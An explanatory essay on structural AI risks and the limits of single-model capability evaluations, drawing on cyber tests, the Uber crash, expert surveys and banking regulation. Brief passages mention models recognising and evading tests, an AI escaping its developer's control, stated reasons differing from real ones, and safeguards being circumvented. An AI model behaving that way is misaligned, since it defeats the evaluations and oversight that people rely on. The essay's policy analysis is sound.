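# AI risks that tests of single models cannot detect, and the case for structural regulation

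## What a model test measures and what makes a risk structural

Much of the regulation of advanced AI, and much of the safety policy that AI companies write for themselves, relies on testing. In a model-level test, the developer or a government institute examines what one AI model can do or tends to do, given certain tools and instructions, before it is released. A dangerous capability evaluation is a model-level test that looks for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. An evaluation-centred regime is a set of rules under which a developer's duties to add safeguards, delay a release or report to a regulator depend mainly on the results of such tests.

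Critics of these regimes argue that some risks are not properties of any one model, so testing one model will miss them. Their argument centres on four such risks. Race dynamics are competitive pressures that lead developers or states to take less care than each would choose if the others also took care. Power concentration occurs when AI gives a small group economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these depend on. Multi-agent risk is harm from interactions among several AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own), and it may not appear when evaluators test each agent alone. The critics conclude that governments also need rules about incentives, ownership and how agents interact.

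### From the model to the decision

Evaluators test a checkpoint, a version of a model saved at some point in its training. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Kumail Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer checkpoint with the same product name completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before.

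Evaluators then add prompts and software, known as scaffolding, that let the model run commands, keep notes and try again, because an attacker would do the same. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer commits to scaffolding that makes the test resemble the systems people are likely to build with the model. The reviewers gave the framework half marks for showing that the developer's efforts would match those of a real attacker. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and users pay for) it spent. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or a small budget, and a model can gain ability after the test when users add tools or computing power.

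The tasks stand in for harm that nobody can safely cause. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. In simulations, it must chain together many steps of an attack. The corporate network simulation had 32 steps but no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes, so it did not show how the model would perform against a defended and monitored network.

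Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that evaluators choose what a higher score is supposed to mean. A simple average describes performance on these particular tasks. Other statistical methods estimate mastery of underlying skills that the researchers specify, and the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

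To turn a test score into a rule, someone has to set a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method, which is to define the level of capability at which misuse could occur and then map that level to a measurable score on the task suite. A threshold can also be defined in words. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. That definition contains no percentage, so people have to judge whether the evidence meets it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

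The last step is the decision, and OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, which under its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later it released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. It also limited access to the most powerful cyber tools, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported. The evaluations worked as intended by changing how one company handled one model.

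Even a well-run test of this kind establishes only that a model has an ability, not how likely someone is to use it or how much damage they would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities sources of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against which targets, and how well those targets defend themselves. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos similarly note, as Epoch AI reports, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without a cyber catastrophe.

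A test can support an argument that a model is unable to do something. Shah and colleagues say developers would typically use these evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capability. This is good reasoning about misuse, at least if the evaluators tried hard enough, because a model that cannot find a security flaw cannot help anyone exploit it. The reasoning does not apply to harms that require no rare or forbidden ability, and many of the harms critics have in mind could come from models doing ordinary work well.

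### The last link and the long chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave these risks their usual name, structural. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. The remedies are then to restrict the malicious user or make the engineer more careful, and both assume that changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. A structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

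They apply this both to how technology can change the situation in which people make decisions and to how that situation can change the way people build technology.

They use the European railways of 1914 to illustrate how technology can change a situation. The continental powers planned to send conscript armies to the front by train, on timetables that their general staffs had spent years perfecting. According to The National Archives, the French plan involved nearly 3 million men and 4,278 trains, and could not be changed once it had begun. Russia found that it could not mobilise only in part. Germany responded to Russia's full mobilisation with its own, and each government's defensive plan looked like an attack to another government. Testing every locomotive in Europe would not have revealed this danger, because it did not come from a fault in the trains.

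Historians disagree about whether the timetables caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor argued that a plan, once set in motion, could not be stopped. The National Archives also gives the rival view, that conflicting alliances brought on the war and the railways were only a catalyst. A forum of historians at H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) still called "war by timetable" a vexed question, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the dispute. The case illustrates a mechanism well, but it is poor evidence for how often that mechanism leads to disaster.

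Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a car crash to show how the situation can shape the technology. In March 2018 a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the vehicle look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

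*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), came out nine months after their article and complicates the story. According to the report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded its record of her movement at each switch. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber said it had built in because of concerns about false alarms. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Uber had designed the car to use its own system instead. Both companies gave technical reasons for this, including possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations,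 which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

So the vision system was part of the problem, and the reasons given to investigators for the missing brakes were technical. The NTSB named the human operator, distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". The summary of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists six new recommendations, only one of them to Uber and the other five to federal and state authorities and an association of motor vehicle administrators.

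An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but that is compatible with the structural reading, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is about the level of risk. If companies go on testing unfinished cars on public roads with weak oversight and a single bored operator, replacing one operator barely changes the chance that someone gets hit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this idea to AI companies, arguing that they can complete every safety process, including model evaluations, and still drift toward failure. The argument is an analogy with three earlier technological disasters, so it is better read as a hypothesis about AI companies than as a finding.

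On this approach, a structural risk arises from incentives, the distribution of power or interaction, and would remain even if any one actor or model behaved better. Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, use nearly the same definition. Theirs covers harms from multi-agent dynamics that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, defines structural risks more loosely, as arising from interactions among the components of the surrounding system, such as the rules that shape incentives. Almost any harm involves some such interaction. The narrower definition is more useful because one can try to answer whether a change in one person or system would have prevented the harm.

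### Holding the model fixed

One way to check whether a risk is structural is to hold the model fixed, with the same training, tools and test scores, and see whether the risk changes with the number of copies in use, who owns them, or how many competitors the owner has.

The risk from a model can depend on how many people use it, who controls it, and how close its developer's competitors are, none of which changes the model's test score. If a model that screens job applications wrongly rejects a certain kind of candidate, the candidate can apply elsewhere when only one employer uses it, but is kept out of the whole trade when every employer does. Reliance by many users on the same model, so that they fail in the same way at the same time, is known as monoculture. If a model can do most of the work of a government's security services, the danger to citizens depends heavily on whether one unchecked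 leader or several institutions control it. Competition affects how much testing a model gets, since a developer with no rival close behind can spend another month on it.

Checking whether a risk grows with the number of copies is only a rough test of whether it is structural, because ordinary misuse also grows as more people, including more bad actors, use the model. The check therefore needs a second step, which is to see whether the risk falls when one actor changes. If the danger is one criminal with one dangerous tool, stopping the criminal removes most of it. But when ten developers are cutting corners to keep up with each other, one that becomes more careful may mostly lose customers to the other nine, leaving much of the risk in place.

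The check also helps with the phrase "tests cannot capture this", which can mean three quite different things.

One thing that makes a risk structural is that no test of a single model could detect it, however good the test. For example, a developer's market share and number of rivals are not facts about the model.

Sometimes people who say that tests cannot detect a risk mean only that nobody runs a suitable test, though one is possible. Jackson and colleagues criticize current methods for examining capabilities in isolation and missing the interplay between multiple agents and cascading failures. Better evaluations might address that criticism, just as AISI could add defenders to its simulated network.

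In the remaining case, the test works and gives a clear result, but the developer cannot fix the problem alone. Anthropic judged Mythos too powerful for general release, but that decision bound only Anthropic, and OpenAI launched a model with similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper's scope partly because, they write, such risks are much harder for a developer to address, since they often require new norms or institutions.

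When critics say that model tests are not enough to address a risk, the right response depends on why. If nobody has tested for the risk yet, that is a reason to build more tests. If a test can detect the risk but the developer can't fix it, the test is still worth running, but somebody else has to act on the result. Regulators have a reason to look for evidence outside the model only if no test of the model could detect the risk.

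### A category with blurred edges

The most common objection is that "structural" does not pick out a clear set of risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, accepts much of the point. It treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but was also partly an accident. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors goes further and says that when things go wrong, the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a harm structural when the cause is "mostly" incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

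The choice of term may also affect who gets blamed. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that the word "accident" makes a neglected danger sound unforeseeable. Rohin Shah replied that "structural" may be worse in this respect, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger thought this a good point, but he worried about the opposite mistake, that people would conclude developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful. The NTSB avoided both errors in the Uber case by criticising the operator, the company and the state in the same report.

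The objection does mean that structural risks can't be counted or ranked as a class against accidents and misuse. It matters less to a regulator, who has to judge whether changing one model or one company would reduce a given risk, and by how much. Some scenarios are also purely structural. The *Clarifications* post describes competent, well-meaning actors who gradually hand over control to increasingly advanced systems because that is the only way to stay economically and militarily competitive. Nobody intends harm or makes a careless mistake, and each system could pass its tests.

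## The case that these risks call for structural regulation

If harm can come from systems that all pass their tests, a government needs something besides tests. Critics of evaluation-centred regimes reach that conclusion in five steps:

1. Some of the gravest risks from AI depend on relations among actors, such as who competes with whom, who depends on whom, and whose systems interact.
2. A test of one model holds those relations fixed.
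3. So a clean test result gives no information about these risks.
4. So rules that take effect only when a test finds something will not act on them.
5. So governments need other levers, which change the relations themselves.

Step 2 is almost true by definition, since facts such as how many rivals a developer has lie outside the model. Someone could deny it by using a broader definition of a test, which might include running many agents together, but that would no longer be a test of a single model.

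Step 3 is a bit too strong. If a test showed that no model could do an accountant's work, nobody would need to worry this year about AI replacing accountants, so a test of ordinary work can give some evidence about gradual disempowerment. But dangerous capability evaluations do not cover ordinary work, and a model with none of the abilities they test for could still do the accounts. Step 3 should therefore claim only that a clean result on those evaluations gives very little information about structural risks.

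Step 4 holds only for regimes in which a test result creates duties only for the developer. A capability threshold can also trigger a structural rule. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, proposes "Institutional Safety Levels", which would tie AI capabilities to safeguards in courts, agencies and legislatures, much as developers' frameworks tie them to safeguards on the model. For example, if a court went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, have a human sign off and offer an appeal.

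Step 5 needs a premise missing from the list, that some available rule would reduce the risk with tolerable drawbacks, and that existing law and ordinary adaptation would not. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the view, which they associate with Hayek, that societies will adjust to AI without central design, as they did to the printing press. They reply that societies may now have to adjust in years rather than decades, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would carry out the adjustment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that safety is not a property of a model but put more faith in resilience than in restrictions on AI companies.

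The argument depends most on the word "gravest" in step 1. Every test misses something, and a regulator can accept that if the test misses only minor harms.

### How experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

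For each risk within their own expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

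| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Experts rated competitive dynamics and power centralisation as severe, on average, as the two risks that dangerous capability evaluations test for. They gave them a somewhat lower chance of leading to catastrophe, but the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot (12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities). When all the experts picked their three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and ahead of dangerous capabilities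 (21.6%).

Multi-agent risks fell outside the top five for severity. One expert called them "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", which may partly explain the ranking. Loss of human agency, probably the closest of the 24 categories to gradual disempowerment, also fell outside the top five, but a five-year horizon is poorly suited to assessing a harm that is slow by definition.

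So the study supports the claim that races and power concentration are serious risks about as well as it supports that claim for the risks that model tests are built to find. Its support is weaker for the other two risks.

I would not rely heavily on the absolute numbers, which Saeri and colleagues warn against reading as calibrated frequencies. The experts who volunteered for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and they rated only the fields they knew, where they may worry most. Comparisons between risks are more reliable, as long as the bias is similar across fields.

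The categories also overlap. The study defined competitive dynamics as an AI race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Some of the resulting harm would come from a particular faulty model that a good test might catch.

The mitigation figures are also some evidence against the view that structural risks are especially hard to reduce. The experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half and became the lowest of the four for which the study gives an exact figure. The risk from power centralisation was more persistent. But the scenario named no policies, so the experts may have imagined anything from better testing to an international treaty. Saeri and colleagues conclude that model-level safeguards cannot resolve structural dynamics such as economies of scale in computing, but this is their interpretation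 of the experts' comments, since the survey did not ask which measures would work.

### A flood of acceptable letters

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues provide a concrete case that makes it easier to judge whether model tests miss such risks. They treat a public institution as a loop in which citizens make demands, officials process them, and decisions come back in a form that people can contest. They describe seven ways AI could break this loop and ask whether better-behaved models would help with each.

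Good model behaviour does little to reduce three of the seven risks. AI-written submissions can overwhelm an agency, political content can arrive faster than anyone can check it, and institutions that need people less can become less accountable to them. In three others, the training that makes models safe and agreeable contributes to the harm. Similarly trained models narrow the range of ideas in public debate, assistants trained to please reinforce what each user already believes, and a government that buys a model also gets its developer's values. The seventh risk is official decisions that nobody can audit. Research on models would help somewhat with this risk, because part of the difficulty is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

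The swamped agency is the clearest example. Many agencies are legally required to accept and process comments from the public. Writing a comment takes effort, which has kept the volume down to roughly what the staff can read. With a language model, one person can produce thousands of distinct, plausible comments with almost no effort. An evaluator who examined any one of them might find it polite, accurate and within the developer's rules, because the harm comes only from the number of comments the agency receives.

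Checking identities would not fully solve this problem. Officials have long treated fluency and careful argument as rough signs of how much people know and care. Those signs would no longer be reliable if every comment came from a real, verified citizen who had help from AI. The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but then the sorting system's mistakes would determine who gets heard.

I find this a convincing illustration of steps 2 and 3, but weaker evidence that the harm is already happening. The actual flood of public records requests that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe came after the 2020 US election, when activists overwhelmed local offices without using advanced tools, and Maricopa County had to move staff away from election work.

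The remedies may also be fairly modest. An agency could have people vote on short statements instead of sending in free text, or consult randomly selected panels of citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also report that in Taiwan in 2024, 447 randomly selected citizens discussed deepfake advertisements and favoured making platforms liable for them. A law followed, and advertisements impersonating public figures fell by 94% within a year. The law changed the platforms' incentives rather than the models. This is a single before-and-after comparison, though, and Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024.

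Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* offers a more general way to sort structural risks, by where their causes lie. Some begin with social structures that predate the AI system, some begin with the system and spread outward, and some are feedback loops in which each makes the other worse. An arms race between states would belong to the first group, and the flood of comments to the second. The distinction helps a regulator see where to intervene, although a risk of either kind can become a feedback loop if nobody stops it.

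### Two other objections to testing

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on safety engineering, the field that studies disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to reach a similar view of tests. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and machines. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. On this view, good benchmark results are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

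One of their examples shows that testing a single model can sometimes reveal a failure of the whole system. A US healthcare model selected patients for extra care by using past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were worried about bias but still missed the error. A test could have found it by comparing the model's scores with patients' actual health.

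Kroll and colleagues' remedies include senior safety staff, rewards for people who raise doubts, and honest reviews after near misses. A regulator could require all of these from individual companies, so their work supports the claim that model tests are incomplete better than it supports rules on market structure or competition. They also reject talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from harms in real systems, so they would disagree with some other critics about which risks are gravest.

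*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) objects to a common kind of proposal in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Its first reason is that nobody can yet reliably tell from examining a finished AI how it will behave once deployed. In one of its examples, a researcher running simulated evolution measured each mutant organism in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

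His second reason is that an advanced AI could do serious harm before release, for instance by escaping the environment where its developer trains or tests it.

Neither reason concerns relations among actors. If Korzekwa is right, tests are unreliable even for the model being tested, and the natural response is to regulate development and distrust clean results. OpenAI's framework partly addresses his second point by requiring safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may be a useful part of a larger approach, and he proposes no alternative because he is unsure which ones are viable. His argument supports structural regulation only indirectly, because it makes less sense to base every duty on a clean result if regulators have less reason to trust it.

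### What banking regulation adds

Banking is the obvious precedent for supervising both the members of a system and the system as a whole. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of capital meets a rule that capital must equal at least 5% of assets. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital. To get back to 5%, it has to sell $19 of assets and use the money to pay off debt, which leaves it with $80 of assets. This is prudent for a single bank, but if every bank holds the same assets, they all sell at once, the price falls again, and each bank's sales push the others below the 5% minimum.

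Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one by one. Afterwards, the international Basel III rules added requirements aimed at the whole system, including a capital buffer that authorities can raise for all banks during a credit boom and extra capital for banks whose failure would endanger the rest. Regulators call supervision of single banks microprudential and supervision of the system macroprudential.

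Some AI risks closely resemble risks in banking. A thousand firms that rely on one model are like banks that all hold the same asset, and trading agents that respond to each other could produce the same spiral of individually sensible sales that banks can. In both cases, the supervisor needs to know how much the firms or agents have in common and how they are connected, which a test of only one of them will not reveal.

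The comparison with bank regulation fits gradual disempowerment and power concentration much less well. Bank supervisors can measure exposure in money, and banks keep accounts of what they owe each other, but lost human influence has no comparable unit. A banking crisis is sudden and hard to miss, while a slow loss of influence may never produce a moment that forces governments to act. Macroprudential rules also assume a public authority that stands above the banks and acts in the public interest. If the worry is that a government will use AI to escape the checks on its power, giving that government more supervisory power could make things worse.

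The crisis was also partly a failure to assess individual products. Kroll and colleagues stress that new financial instruments gave people both a reason and a means to understate risk. Even system-wide stress tests start from each bank's own accounts. The precedent therefore supports adding a second layer of supervision, but it gives no reason to test models less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise present their proposals as a complement to work on models.

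### Whether testing crowds out other rules

A stronger charge is that testing makes structural rules less likely. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made a version of this argument in 2023, when it said that audits of algorithms can entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from structural responses. A clean test result might reassure people about risks the test never covered, and a testing law might use up the limited time legislators have for AI. Evaluators also depend on the tested firms for access, which gives those firms influence over what gets tested.

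The evidence for false assurance comes mainly from other industries. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. This is good evidence that a favourable result in one setting can mislead people about another. But the regulators were misled about crashes, the danger they were already examining. Crowding out would require people to relax about a different kind of danger, and it is less obvious that anyone would take a model passing a cyber evaluation as a sign that power will stay dispersed.

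The car industry is a suggestive case for the point about political attention. Kroll and colleagues recall that the industry long promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) challenged it. That narrow framing seems to have held back a broader one. But the next year Congress responded with federal safety standards for vehicles, which are a form of product regulation.

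The dependence on tested firms is real, but its effect on legislation is hard to isolate. Saeri and colleagues note that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation instead. Developers would have that motive even if nobody tested models.

Direct evidence of crowding out might be a competition bill that legislators dropped because they had already passed a testing law, or a comparison between countries that adopted testing early and countries that did not. Banking comes fairly close, since supervisors checked single banks for decades and governments adopted system-wide rules only after a disaster. The narrow rules may have crowded out the broad ones, but the delay would also be expected if governments tend to act after disasters. The new rules also drew on data and staff that the supervision of single banks had built up.

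This evidence makes false assurance a reasonable worry, but it only weakly supports the plausible claim that testing displaces structural legislation. Regulators could reduce false assurance with little effort by requiring every published test result to list the risks that the test did not cover.

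## Three other views: tests at the centre, layered governance and resilience

Few people who work on AI policy think a model test covers everything, so they mostly disagree about how to handle the risks that tests miss. Some want to keep tests at the centre of the rules but make them stricter and compulsory. Others want to keep the tests and add rules for the products, companies, agents and data centres around the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, would put most of the effort into making society harder to damage.

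### Tests at the centre

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that the model is one sensible place to intervene. He was replying to an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor denied that safety is a property of models. O'Keefe holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system built on it or the setting where people use it. He writes that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This supports including tests in the rules, but putting them at the centre requires further argument.

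One such argument is that tests can give early warning, because many of the feared harms need a capable model. A government can't replace its soldiers or tax officials with AI until some model can do their work, so measuring capability should reveal the danger in advance. Shah and colleagues want evaluations to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level, so that developers have safeguards ready when it gets there. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, a test of a frontier model gives hospitals and power companies roughly that much notice before models with similar abilities become publicly available.

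Advocates of structural regulation reply that some of these risks hardly depend on how capable the models are. Developers race because they expect a prize, and they can expect it years before any model does something dangerous. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, even though the trading programs were far less capable than a modern language model.

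Warnings from evaluations can also come too late. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do or reliably forecast what future models will do. It concludes that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main safeguard, even for the risks that evaluators look for.

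Supporters of testing also argue that a rule must be specific to be enforceable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what a government worries about and what it can measure. A test score can serve as such a threshold if someone fixes the critical level in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on the level while designing the test, so that they don't debate it during the evaluation. A court can then check whether a model reached that level, which is much easier than deciding whether competition among developers has become unsafe.

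*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes what can happen without such a rule. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. Sexton wants compulsory review before release, either by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or by licensed private auditors. He also wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

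Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would give the courts a larger role. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after the June directive, although the rule would protect its competitors too.

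A standard like the one in the draft would not cover a government that no longer needs its civil servants, or a thousand employers that all reject the same candidates, because neither harm has one of the three causes the draft lists.

Evaluations also leave more room for dispute than a fixed threshold suggests. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risk, but Jackson and colleagues report that the Code does not define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that evaluations depend on, such as that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats and that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real harm. Developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators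 to make developers state and defend their assumptions, and a lawyer could dispute each one in court.

Structural rules can set specific thresholds for market share or revenue. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's policy framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Sexton concedes that a president could use CAISI's power to block releases for reasons other than safety, and that auditors could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit pay them. A badly designed testing regime could therefore concentrate power further.

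The remaining argument for keeping tests at the centre is that structural measures impose heavy burdens to prevent speculative harms. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines one of the most drastic proposals, a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart wrote *Declare and Justify*. The treaty would restrict research and ban clusters of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The post's author doubts that it would work, because it exempts consumer devices. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model over the public internet, partly on consumer graphics cards.

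The author would instead require the ten to twelve largest developers to pass an independent audit before each release. At present, a company that suspects its model is dangerous can't hold it back without losing ground to its rivals. If they all have to pass the same audit, a cautious company loses less ground. This is probably the best answer to race dynamics that supporters of testing have, because the audit would change every large developer's incentives at once.

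But the audit only helps with developers the rule covers. The author would start in California, and admits that copying and open release spread abilities to smaller developers, sometimes too fast for a spending threshold to catch. The post also leaves open how auditors should handle models that recognise a test.

A global treaty is also an unusually restrictive structural measure. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced far less restrictive curbs, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Testing burdens developers too. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) treats this burden as a central difficulty in applying the EU's evaluation duties.

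The catastrophes that dangerous capability evaluations are meant to prevent are also speculative, since they have not happened. Baker Botts notes that the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. Sexton agrees that catastrophic effects are still theoretical, but points out that the capabilities, especially in cyber, already exist. Supporters of testing have better evidence, since evaluators can measure an ability now, while forecasts about the distribution of power have little comparable evidence.

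### Capability that arrives after the test

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different reason not to rely mainly on tests before release. The eleven researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, include Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019. They argue that more and more progress comes from non-model gains, meaning improvements that don't depend on a better underlying model. Most current rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used in training.

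Inference gain comes from spending more computing power each time someone uses the model. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 2% of independent attempts, and the user can tell when an attempt has worked. An evaluator who tries 10 times has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while a user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance.

Goemans and colleagues also cite real cases. Researchers got a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini through a new way of scaling inference. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, without the safeguards a developer can build into its own service. If extra computing power lets open models catch up with closed ones, the safeguards on closed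 models offer less protection.

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds ignore inference. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) also uses training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. This is a fault in how the rules select models for scrutiny. Evaluators can still let a model use a lot of compute during a test.

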